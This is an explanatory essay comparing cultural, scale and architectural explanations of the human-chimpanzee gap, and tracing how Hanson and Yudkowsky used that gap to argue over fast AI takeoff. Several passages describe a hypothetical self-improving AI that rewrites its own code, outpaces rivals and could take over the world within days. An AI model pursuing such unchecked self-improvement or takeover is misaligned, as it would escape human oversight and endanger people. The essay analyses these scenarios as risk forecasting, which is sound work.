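# Cumulative culture versus brain architecture in explaining the human leap over chimpanzees

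## What is the leap from chimpanzee to human, and why did it enter an argument about AI?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Since then, humans have settled every continent, invented writing and put people on the Moon, while chimpanzees still live wild in Africa and use sticks and stones as tools. Humans may have pulled ahead because their brains are better designed, because their brains are bigger, or because each generation could start from what earlier ones had learned. Anthropologists, comparative psychologists and neuroscientists study this question. It became a stock example in arguments about AI after 2008, when two American bloggers drew opposite lessons from it about how suddenly machines might overtake people.

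### The 2008 debate

The two bloggers were Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote for Overcoming Bias. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist at a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued in alternating posts through November and December 2008 and debated in person in 2011. The institute then collected the whole exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

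The terms "takeoff" and "foom" come from this argument and its successors. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. The debaters used "foom" to mean a very fast takeoff in which one AI project improves its own system until it outstrips the rest of the world.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky did not correct that guess in his reply printed in the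 book.

Hanson doubted that one small team would own the result of the next great economic transition, but later retellings tend to reduce the quarrel to speed alone. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for example, describes Hanson as expecting gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries, and Yudkowsky as expecting it to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson expected faster change than this suggests. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted during the debate, Hanson had written that the transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month.

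Hanson's cautionary example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat the process. Hanson argued that if any small group with a head start could have pulled far ahead of the rest of the economy, it should have been this one. But the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In Hanson's view, an effective tool needs both a few key ideas and "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

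Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare a computer mouse to a self-improving AI. Hanson summarised the case for foom roughly as follows. People mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts, whereas a machine intelligence could rewrite all its own source code. As it gets smarter, it gets better at improving itself, so its growth speeds up. With a large enough advantage in growth rate, a single computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to smart enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky, who admitted he was writing in a hurry, replied with his own version, in which an AI that uses its ideas to improve itself either makes little progress or, above some threshold, improves explosively.

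Nobody in 2008 had a self-improving AI to examine, so Hanson and Yudkowsky looked for precedents. Hanson, who was interested in growth rates, listed animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought a faster mode of growth than the one before. Yudkowsky thought farming and industry did not belong on the list. He recognised two earlier events of comparable size, the first self-copying molecule and the human brain. Both men therefore had to explain the rise of humans, and chimpanzees were the natural comparison. Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains* used the comparison as a sign that a few million years of changes to a brain can have enormous consequences. Hanson answered that humans had got ahead by accumulating and sharing insights.

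### What the terms mean

Explaining that disagreement requires four more terms. The *architecture* of a brain or an AI system is how it is organised and which learning procedures it runs, not its size or what it has learned. *Scale* is the quantity of neurons, computation or data, with the design held fixed. Doubling the neurons in a chimpanzee brain while keeping the same wiring plan would change its scale, whereas adding a new circuit for handling grammar would change its architecture.

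*Social learning* is learning from what others do, say or write instead of by one's own trial and error. The archaeologist Alastair Key (2026) notes in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* that chimpanzee populations, like human ones, differ in their socially learned foraging habits. *Cumulative culture* is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. Steelmaking is an example because nobody works it out alone, whereas a clever ape might work out without help how to fish termites from a mound with a stem.

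### Six million years, unevenly filled

Humans are cousins of chimpanzees, not their descendants. Both have been evolving for the same length of time since their lineages split, which *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. In the phrase "from chimpanzee to human", the chimpanzee stands in for their common ancestor, which no one has seen.

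How closely chimpanzees resemble the last ancestor they shared with humans is open to argument. The anthropologist Michael Wilson (2021), in *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, judges that the ancestor was more like a chimpanzee than a human, and that it surely had no language, did not cook and did not habitually walk upright. Beyond that he is cautious. Fossils of African apes from the period are sparse. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, yet they rarely use tools, hunt little and live in groups that females dominate. One reconstruction Wilson discusses suggests that the ancestor's social life was closer to a gorilla's. The broad judgment is probably enough for the argument about AI, which requires only that the ancestor lacked the things that now set humans apart. Inferring the ancestor's exact abilities from a chimpanzee's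 test scores is harder to justify.

The dates below are approximate. The last column gives the share of the time since the human-chimpanzee split that had passed by each date, assuming the split was six million years ago.

| Event | Years ago | Time already elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 5.5–6.3 million | – |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 45% |
| First handaxes | 1.75 million | 71% |
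| Clear reliance on cumulative culture | 600,000 | 90% |
| Brains of roughly modern size | 300,000 | 95% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 99.8% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 99.9% |

The oldest known tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya, but they are unlikely to be the first ever made. Key's statistical estimate, based on the spacing of the known sites, puts the start of deliberate stone flaking nearer 3.9 million years ago. The date for reliance on cumulative culture, about 600,000 years ago, comes from a study of how complex stone tools became over time. That is when the evidence becomes clear, but the practice may be older.

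Between those two dates, our ancestors apparently passed skills on for a very long time without adding much to them. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, took the dated African sites of the Oldowan, the earliest widespread style of toolmaking, and tested whether any of the four visible gaps in the record was too long to be an accident of sampling. None was, so they found no sign that toolmaking knowledge had died out between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago. They think social learning is the most likely reason, but allow that toolmakers could have lost the skill and reinvented it many times. Reinvention is plausible for tools this simple, since orangutans can produce such tools spontaneously when they have the right stones and setting, according to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*. The same paper reports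 that the technology stayed at the same primitive level for well over a million years, so however the skill persisted, toolmakers were not yet building on earlier inventions as people later did in going from the steam engine to the railway.

Brains were growing over the same period. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, report that braincase volume increased fourfold over about seven million years, and stress that the growth came in irregular episodes. The date for "modern-sized" brains depends as much on definition as on evidence. Early members of our species at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, some 300,000 years ago, had brains of about the same volume as people have now, but *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* describes their braincases as still elongated, without the rounded vault of living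 people.

The most important fact in the table is that brains of modern volume existed for about 290,000 years before anyone farmed. This gap alone does not settle whether culture or brain architecture explains the leap. Someone who favours culture will take it as a sign that the brain was ready long before the achievements came, and that people spent the interval accumulating knowledge. Someone who favours architecture can reply that the brain's organisation may have kept changing after its volume levelled off, and that even 300,000 years is short by the standards of animal evolution.

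### One word for two things

Much of the confusion comes from the word "leap", which covers both individual ability (what one mind can do unaided) and collective achievement (what a population has built up over time).

No single person could have carried out the Moon landing of 1969. The astronauts could not have built the engines, and the engineers who designed the engines could not have mined and refined the metal or derived the mathematics from scratch. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project, relying on physics, metallurgy and arithmetic that others had worked out and written down over centuries. An engineer from the project who had instead grown up alone in a forest, with no language or teachers, could not have built a rocket and might not have made even a handaxe.

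A rocket is direct evidence of what humans can achieve collectively, but only indirect evidence of their individual abilities. Taking part in a large body of knowledge requires a mind that can absorb some of it, and human minds evidently can. NASA trained a chimpanzee called Ham to pull levers and sent him into space in 1961, but no amount of schooling would have let him check the trajectory. Still, the rocket doesn't show how much more individual ability than a chimpanzee's a human needs to take part.

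The two senses are easy to confuse. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describing Yudkowsky's view, lists what "suddenly" appeared in the passage from chimpanzee to human: tool use, language, abstract thought, mathematics, swords, guns, nuclear bombs and spaceships. Tool use is not unique to humans, since wild chimpanzees also make and use tools. Almost every child learns language within a few years, wherever it grows up, whereas nuclear bombs appeared in 1945, in one country, hundreds of thousands of years after brains like those of their designers evolved, so an explanation of language may not explain the bomb.

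### Three explanations that can be combined

The first candidate explanation is better design. In this view, evolution changed how the brain is organised or how it learns in the human lineage, which made possible abilities that an ordinary ape brain of any size would lack. The second is scale. In this view, a human brain is an ape brain with many more neurons, and the extra neurons produced the new abilities. The third is accumulated culture. Individual humans may be only moderately cleverer than other apes, but they learn from each other well enough for knowledge to accumulate, and this accumulated knowledge separates us from chimpanzees.

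The evidence doesn't require choosing only one of these explanations, though people often argue as if it did. A small change in brain design might have mattered chiefly because it made people better at copying one another, in which case design started the leap and culture produced most of it. More neurons might have had the same effect with no change in design. Culture can also affect the brain through gene-culture coevolution, in which learned practices change which genes natural selection favours, and those genes change what a population can learn. In a familiar example of this process, adults in several populations that took up herding evolved the ability to digest milk. Key describes a much older and more speculative loop, in which better foraging techniques gave early humans a richer diet, which helped to feed a larger brain, which made more complex foraging possible. If something like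 that happened, there may be no clean way to assign percentages of the leap to brains and culture, because each was partly a product of the other.

The three explanations nonetheless lead to different predictions about AI. If a modest improvement in design made the difference, an AI project that found a comparable improvement might quickly overtake all the others, as Yudkowsky feared. If scale made the difference, ability should rise with the computing power and data that developers can afford, quickly or slowly depending on whether there are thresholds. If accumulated culture made the difference, Hanson's view looks more plausible. He expected many people and firms to add small insights that soon leak to their competitors, and no single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

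## How does the argument from chimpanzees to a fast AI takeoff work?

Yudkowsky never set the argument out as a single chain. He scattered its parts over his 2008 posts and a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains are closely related, yet what the two species can do differs enormously.
2. Most of the difference between the brains lies in their algorithms, meaning the procedures they run, and little of it in their size.
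3. Improvements to those algorithms kept paying off all the way up to humans.
4. Natural selection found the improvements without foresight, so a designer that understands minds should find more of them, and sooner.
5. An AI that improves its own design becomes better at improving it, so its gains compound.

### The 2008 dialogue

In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched the universe's whole history without meeting an intelligence and are now arguing about early humans. Believer expects brains and language to produce complex machines within centuries, whereas natural selection needs hundreds of thousands of years. Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this. He adds that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with the human line, so if humans turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be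 95% as good.

Believer answers that "you might get discontinuous returns on brain complexity". In other words, a small addition to a brain might at some point bring a disproportionate gain in ability. Pressed for a reason, he suggests several:

- Learning may compound during childhood, so that a slightly better learner is far ahead by adulthood.
- Slightly better machinery for abstraction may let a mind skip much larger stretches of a problem.
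- A brain may become powerful enough to control itself, which starts a feedback loop.
- Thinking may have a critical threshold, where a single missing gear separates walking from flying.
- The human line may have started down a steep genetic slope, with many changes in sequence, that chimpanzees have not yet reached.

Believer adds that all of these explanations may be true and that their effects may multiply. They would have different implications for AI. A missing gear is the most alarming, because a programmer might add it in an afternoon, while a long sequence of genetic changes may have no counterpart in software.

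Yudkowsky leaned towards a long sequence of improvements. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guessed that modelling other individuals led to better self-modelling, which made language possible, and that language led to politics, which rewarded outwitting people. He wrote that "we fell up the stairs", meaning that each improvement happened to put another within reach, so natural selection need not have sped up at any point. He called the guess unoriginal and noted that it rested on a sample size of one. In another post that winter, he granted that evolution could not literally have built a machine around a gear that did not yet exist. He thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans only lightly suggested a threshold, because a few million years leave time for much complex adaptation.

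The dialogue already includes a role for culture. Believer says that ideas, not brains, will accumulate, and that chimpanzees miss out because explaining an idea to one takes more than the chimpanzee can give back. The better brain therefore matters here mainly because it gives access to a shared stock of ideas, and Hanson could have accepted much of that.

When a commenter asked how this was anything more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He said he meant to counter absurdity bias, the habit of dismissing a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. Another commenter thought the parable showed that radical change was possible but not that it was probable. That seems right, and the 2013 report is needed to argue that such change is probable.

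### Why credit the algorithms?

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn very little from this, because most of the differences are "almost certainly algorithmic". *Australopithecus*, a genus of upright-walking human relatives, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Because selection can change the size of an organ quickly, he argues, humans would have evolved much faster if that brain had only needed to be four times larger.

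This assumes that a bigger brain would have been worth having all along, which may not be true. Large brains need a lot of food, and large heads make birth dangerous, as Yudkowsky himself points out. If a poor diet kept brains small for most of the period, or if there was too little worth learning, brains would have grown slowly even with no change in their algorithms. The long delay suggests that something besides size had to change, but that could have been the diet or the culture.

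Later in the report, Yudkowsky says that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments. He does not think this contradicts his argument. Complex machinery evolves one step at a time, because a mutation that helps only alongside another cannot spread until the other is common. A few hundred thousand generations are too few to build a new organ that way. But if evolution had time only for adjustments, either the adjustments themselves had extraordinarily large effects or something outside the brain multiplied their effects. Yudkowsky's argument requires the first explanation to be largely true.

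His narrower argument about hardware is stronger. Human evolution required better algorithms and a brain about four times as large, far short of a hundredfold increase. At least over the range from ape to human, this is evidence against the view, held by some people, that runaway AI is impossible because each equal step in intelligence would require many times more computing power than the last. The evidence is weaker if much of what humans can do comes from knowledge stored outside any one person's head, because the larger brain then produced a smaller gain than the Moon landing suggests.

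### What growing brains show

The report's most original argument is about energy. The body divides its energy among the brain, the immune system and other uses. If a little more energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour individuals whose bodies shifted energy from the brain to the immune system. This shift would stop once a little more energy brought about the same benefit everywhere. A species that has had time to adapt should therefore be near this balance.

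The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky supposes that a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If our ancestors were already clever enough to outwit any deer, more cleverness would gain them nothing, and selection should favor smaller brains, which use less energy. The same should happen if extra neurons had stopped adding much ability. Because brains grew instead, Yudkowsky concludes that better thinking must still have been bringing real gains in fitness, and larger brains real gains in thinking.

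Economists call the same pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, light becomes cheaper, and people may buy so much more of it that total spending on lighting rises. In Yudkowsky's account, better algorithms let brains do more thinking with the same energy, and evolution then favored so much more thinking that the brain's total energy use rose.

He gives no formula, but a toy model shows how much the argument can establish. Let A be the efficiency of the brain's algorithms and E the energy the brain uses, so that the amount of thinking is A × E. Suppose one more unit of thinking adds P / (A × E)^g to fitness, where P is how much the environment rewards thinking and g is how fast the reward falls off as thinking increases. If each unit of energy is worth a constant amount of fitness elsewhere in the body, fitness is highest when E is proportional to P^(1/g) × A^(1/g −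 1).

The table starts with a brain that uses 20% of the body's energy and changes one thing at a time.

| How fast the reward falls off | Algorithms improve as in Yudkowsky's example | Surroundings reward thinking 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (g = 0.5) | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| In proportion (g = 1) | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Steeply (g = 2) | 19.5% | 21.0% |

The middle column shows Yudkowsky's argument. Better algorithms lead to larger brains only where the reward for additional thinking falls off slowly. So if better algorithms were what changed, the growth in brain size rules out a steep fall. Returns could still diminish, because even in the top row each unit of thinking is worth less than the one before.

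The right-hand column shows a problem for the argument. If the surroundings begin to reward thinking more, the brain grows in every row, even though the algorithms stay the same. A richer culture could have raised that reward. An ape with an unusually good memory gains little from it if its neighbours know nothing worth remembering, but it would gain a good deal if it were born among toolmakers and fire-keepers. Some anthropologists think culture drove brain growth in this way. Food that was easier to get would also have enlarged the brain, by making the energy it used easier to supply.

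So brain growth in human ancestors shows that cognition had become more useful, but not why. The reason matters for forecasting AI. If better algorithms made cognition more useful, an AI might make a similar gain by improving its own. But cognition may instead have become more useful because there was more to learn from others, in which case the gain depended on them.

Yudkowsky adds several caveats to the argument. A bigger brain has to produce better thinking, and better thinking has to produce more offspring. The second link can be weak, since John von Neumann, his model of a genius, had only one child. Sexual selection could also exaggerate the advantage of better thinking. If everyone prefers the wittiest mate, someone slightly wittier would have disproportionately more offspring, but an AI working on a problem in biology would get no such disproportionate benefit from a slight edge.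 He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, and infers that selection for brain size alone has not been strong recently. He concedes that we can learn "very little quantitatively" about the returns on bigger brains from the fourfold growth.

### From blind search to self-improvement

Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI depends on the improvements having stayed worthwhile as brains got better. His first evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By his figures, the later stretch took 1.8 million years and the earlier one 3.2 million. He also raises the objection that these are three labels on a fossil record, and nobody has shown that the two stretches brought equal gains in ability. He answers with an impression, more or less presented as such, that the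 tools, campfires and throat anatomy "just sort of look linear" or better.

His second piece of evidence comes from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. With an advantage one hundredth as large, the chance is 0.06% and the time is over two million years. Mutations to the brain can't have become nearly useless along the way, or they would hardly have spread at all. But fitness here means success in producing offspring, so a mutation that did very little for raw thinking power could still have given a large advantage in a group with a lot to teach.

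Yudkowsky then compares evolution with an engineer. Natural selection cannot plan, so it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, which is useless until it is complete. A person can picture the whole wheel and build it. Yudkowsky infers that anything that was easy for evolution should be no harder for engineers, once they have made up its head start of hundreds of millions of years. Chimpanzees matter to the argument because they share most of their neural architecture with humans. He calls human intelligence the icing on a cake that was already there. He would be astonished if engineers who took eighty years to build a mind like that of *Homo erectus* needed another ninety to build a human one.

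This comparison understates one advantage evolution had, which is that it tested every design over whole lifetimes, in real bodies, for millions of years. A designer with foresight still has to know what to change. The argument also depends on first having something like an ape brain to improve. In a footnote Yudkowsky allows that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like its brain, much as chess programs beat people at chess and can do nothing else. If AI developers take such a route, the short evolutionary distance from ape to human is weak evidence of how far they have left to go.

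The last step of the argument, which leads to an explosion, is that a self-improving AI would do the work of improving itself, whereas natural selection improved brains without their help. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky compared this to owning bonds. An investor who spends the interest each year has a level income, but if they use it to buy more bonds, their wealth grows exponentially. He reasoned that if steady pressure from outside was enough to turn apes into humans, a process that grows stronger as the mind improves should do much more.

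Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The chain reaction depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. With k at 0.9994, the reaction dies away. Fermi's team reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. For a self-improving AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. The threshold he had described to Hanson corresponds to a k of one, and he expected steady progress only in a narrow band around it.

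Whether k exceeds one depends on how much better at research each improvement makes the AI and how much harder the next improvement is to find. If an AI doubles in ability and works twice as fast, but its next doubling takes four times as much work, its progress slows down no matter how thoroughly it reinvests. Evolution provides evidence of how fast the difficulty rises between ape and human, but a takeoff happens above that range. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has given a reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. He also thinks psychology shows how poorly designed people are, and mentions that most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. There is probably room for improvement above the human level, but the comparison with chimpanzees cannot establish how quickly a machine could make those improvements.

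A fast takeoff would be a foom only if the leading project's improvements did not reach its rivals. Yudkowsky points out that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees partly because human genetic innovations never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He expected AI projects to keep their work secret and to be built too differently to use one another's improvements. Hanson's reply focused on this assumption.

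### Does Yudkowsky still argue this way?

He drew the comparison again in December 2017, in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, according to the blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. The post criticizes the comparison for its sample size of one and looks for other cases where more and less intelligent animals live side by side. Chimpanzees share their range with leopards, but their greater intelligence has not given them anything like the power humans have over leopards. This example is more relevant to whether intelligence brings dominance than to how fast intelligence can grow, but it is a good reason not to infer a general law from one pair of species.

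In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected gradual progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces passages in which Yudkowsky emphasized generality. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains were general enough to build a nuclear plant, with "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". This version of the argument attributes more to what people learned after their brains had stopped changing, and uses brain design only to explain why humans could learn such things when chimpanzees could not. Yudkowsky also conceded that AI might follow a different curve, because its developers aim for generality and evolution did not. For the main case he referred back to the 2013 report. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, objected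 that Yudkowsky should stop bringing up chimpanzees if he wants to reason from mechanisms and avoid analogies.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement includes a page called *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* Their answer is "Probably", and chimpanzees are again the leading evidence. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought we could learn very little from the fourfold difference in brain size. Now he and Soares write that, at the level of gross anatomy, the main difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, and they describe a human as running a bigger and "slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". They suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough for AI to take off, or that AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research.

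If size alone might be enough to explain the human leap, the argument becomes more worrying, because AI developers can multiply the size of a system far faster than evolution could. It also becomes harder to use, because neither the history of AI nor the animal record shows which increase in size will matter. Yudkowsky and Soares cite 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for OpenAI's GPT-2, and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 four years later. That thousandfold increase equals about five successive quadruplings, none of which set off a takeoff. Alexander's essay notes that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also multiplied the number of neurons by about four, with little obvious result.

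Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know what took humans past the threshold. They suggest it may have been communication, a grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worthwhile, or something nobody has thought of. They also accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. Their main warning no longer depends on speed, and they expect disaster even from a slow takeoff. They think it decently likely that an AI will improve itself into superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but they use that possibility mainly as a reason to act soon.

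## What did the economist answer, and does a one-time threshold explain the gap?

Hanson's first answer was about who benefits from an innovation, and it left open what had made humans clever. Commenting on *Surprised by Brains* in November 2008, he wrote that chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind better human brains, so the innovation could spread only as humans spread. Among people, new ideas also spread through imitation and conversation. Differences of language and custom slow them down, but enough leaks out to limit the lead of the first people with an idea. Hanson asked what would stop these leaks from continuing with AI.

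Yudkowsky answered that people can use a computer mouse somebody else invented but can't install an improved piece of cortex. Hanson replied that other AIs could install such improvements even if people couldn't, and that Yudkowsky had yet to explain why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the rest. Hanson considered this the central point of the dispute.

The comment assumes that the early innovations were in the brain. Hanson had no rival explanation at the time. In his June 2008 post *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, he said he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment on what had caused their rise. Yudkowsky had just brought up culture, writing that cats' brains never had much cumulative effect on the world because what a cat learns during its life is lost when it dies. Human brains did, because people passed on skills through language and writing. Hanson took this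 to mean that Yudkowsky favored "intergenerational culture" as the explanation, and declined to take a side.

### Culture as the explanation

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. When Yudkowsky asked what had happened between chimpanzees and humans, Hanson answered that humans had developed the ability to transmit culture, which he called "the obvious explanation" for their faster growth. He set out the argument a few days later in a blog post, *Debating Yudkowsky*.

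Hanson wrote that chimpanzees have some culture but not enough of it, because culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Language made human culture more precise and more portable. Humans also had more use for culture because their hands were free and they ranged more widely. Knowing how to make a spear doesn't much help an animal that needs its hands for walking. Hanson gave no mechanism for the threshold, though theorists of cultural evolution have proposed several.

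In the live debate, Hanson also developed his point about leaks by comparing how much latecomers had gained in earlier transitions. He estimated that when farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking over new land and half from locals who copied them and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution, but it needed to work with the rest of northern Europe to build things, and other places could copy it. Chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to benefit, and had too little to offer as partners. Hanson concluded that humans became totally dominant because chimpanzees could share so little in the gains, and that we need no big advantage in brain architecture to explain it.

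This explanation accounts for the lopsided result better than for its cause. Chimpanzees can watch people at work, as children do, so if only the children learn the work, something about their bodies or brains must differ. Hanson partly conceded this on stage, saying that "some architectural thing" might have enabled humans to share culture, but he asked how many more such things there were. He thought a foom would take a series of them.

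Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. He pointed out that human brains were a single new architecture, and that they had cut the time needed to produce some kinds of complex design from millions of years to hours. Hanson asked whether he was imagining a kind of "metaculture" that machines would accumulate and people don't. Yudkowsky replied that a computer that could do what a brain does a million times faster would get through a year's thinking in 31 seconds. That would be a large advantage, but Hanson said rival projects would own fast computers too.

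### Why are there no chimpanzee scientists?

Yudkowsky's other evidence from chimpanzees was that they cannot work as scientists. They know things that people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a branch, but this knowledge doesn't make them better in any field of science. Even an ape raised among people, he said, had not gone on to do research. He compared a mind to a telephone number, since dialing 90% of his number correctly doesn't get you 90% of him.

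Hanson replied that humans have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and that most animals refuse to take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. A chimpanzee might do a simple job for a couple of hours, then smash everything one day the following week. He added that people with low IQs can't work at the top levels of society either, and there is no reason to think they lack some special architecture.

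Yudkowsky then asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson said laboratories have plenty of roles that do not need much intelligence. When Yudkowsky pressed him on whether chimpanzees could innovate, Hanson did not say they could.

Domestication is a reasonable explanation of why chimpanzees don't stack shelves, but it cannot explain why they do no science. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to obey, and dogs are no closer than wolves to doing science. Hanson's remark about IQ is more persuasive. If some people can't do science even though their brains have every part that scientists' brains have, then the chimpanzees' failure doesn't prove that they are missing a part. But most people with low IQs can learn a task from a spoken explanation and then explain it to somebody else. Chimpanzees cannot, and Hanson's account depends on this ability. So his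 reply weakens the case for a special scientific organ in the human brain, but leaves a large difference in individual ability between humans and chimpanzees unexplained.

### Faster growth and modest changes

In his most economic argument, Hanson wrote that whatever appeared first in humans raised the growth rate of the population they could support, as farming and industry did later, rather than immediately raising that population. A mutation that simply made every individual a better hunter would have raised the population to a new level, and it would then have stayed near that level. If a mutation had instead helped people learn one another's discoveries, the population would have stayed the same at first and then grown for as long as discoveries kept coming. Hanson thought the second pattern fitted the record, so he concluded that any improvement in brain architecture must have mainly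 helped innovations spread.

The record is too thin to support much of this. Hanson himself, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on the animal and forager eras "pretty poor", and a one-off rise in population hundreds of thousands of years ago could easily have left no trace. A brain that was better at inventing things would also have raised the growth rate, as long as the inventions survived after their inventors died. The pattern therefore fits either better copying alone or a mixture of better copying and better thinking.

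Hanson was more specific about the brain in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. To learn a skill by sitting next to someone who has it, he said, a learner must observe closely, map the other person's movements onto its own body, and control its hands finely enough to repeat them. Speech requires a mouth that can make many distinct sounds. In his view, chimpanzees could not quite do these things, and modest improvements took humans past the point where culture could accumulate. He thought there was probably no fundamental architectural change to find, and that an individual human without the benefit of culture wouldn't be much better than a chimpanzee.

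Hanson said he was deferring to the literature on human origins, which he took to be in relative agreement. Researchers are more divided than that. Steven Pinker and some other evolutionary psychologists argue that humans are above all flexible improvisers, and that learning from one another adds to an ability individuals already have. Hanson said that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates could change his mind.

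His account is closer to Yudkowsky's than their conclusions suggest, since in both a few changes to an ape brain take one species over a threshold. Such a threshold can explain why similar brains produced very different results, but not what changed in the brain or whether a comparable gain is available to AI. If the gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge, which can happen only once, then an AI with a better brain than ours might get nothing like it.

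### Can the threshold bring the same gain twice?

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky argued both sides of this objection in turn. He began by dividing up the credit for nuclear weapons. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. The more credit we give to any one of population size, writing or better brains, the less is left for the other two.

One objection is that the credit can't be divided this way because every ingredient was necessary. Chimpanzees wired together so that skills passed directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. The sceptic about AI can accept this and still point out that no single brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity alone. Speech and writing let people build on one another's thinking across centuries. If gaining that ability was a one-time threshold, meaning a change that brings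 a large gain only once, then further improvement in brains shouldn't bring a second leap of the same size.

But humans may have only just crossed the threshold. We pass on knowledge slowly, in words, and lose much of it. AIs could transfer a complete skill from one to another, or run thousands of copies of one gifted mind. Yudkowsky suggests that people might be 1% over the threshold rather than 99%. The sceptic finally replies that the first 1% may be worth more than the other 99%.

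Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which that would be true, but he gives no calculation. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose every individual does one unit of thinking, and the best-informed individual in a population of N can also draw on a share c of what each of the others has thought. That individual then has 1 + c × (N − 1) units to work with. Suppose too that a population can achieve whatever its best-informed member can.

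| Share of others' thinking available | 1,000 individuals | 100 million individuals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | about 1 million |
| All of it | 1,000 | 100 million |

A thousand individuals who share 1% of their thinking have 11 units, while a hundred million who share nothing have one. A small group of early humans might have outdone any number of apes in this way. But a thousand individuals who share everything have only 1,000 units, while a hundred million who share 1% have about a million. So a thousand AIs in one company's data centre would still be behind a hundred million people who share 1% of their thinking, even if the AIs communicated perfectly.

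The result depends on the size of the population. For a hundred million individuals, the first 1% of sharing multiplies the total by a million, and going from 1% to full sharing multiplies it by only another 100. For a thousand individuals, the factors are 11 and 91. They are equal in a population of 9,801. If early humans exchanged skills only within small networks, most of the benefit of sharing still lay ahead of them when they crossed the threshold. Software is easy to copy, and in this model just over a million AIs that shared everything would overtake a hundred million people who shared 1%.

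In the model, every unit of thinking is equally useful and nobody repeats anyone else's work. A million copies of the same AI would probably repeat a great deal, which would reduce their total, while faster or better thinking would increase it. A threshold could therefore bring mostly a one-time benefit, but only under particular assumptions about numbers and sharing. Even where the first step matters most, a further hundredfold gain would still be large.

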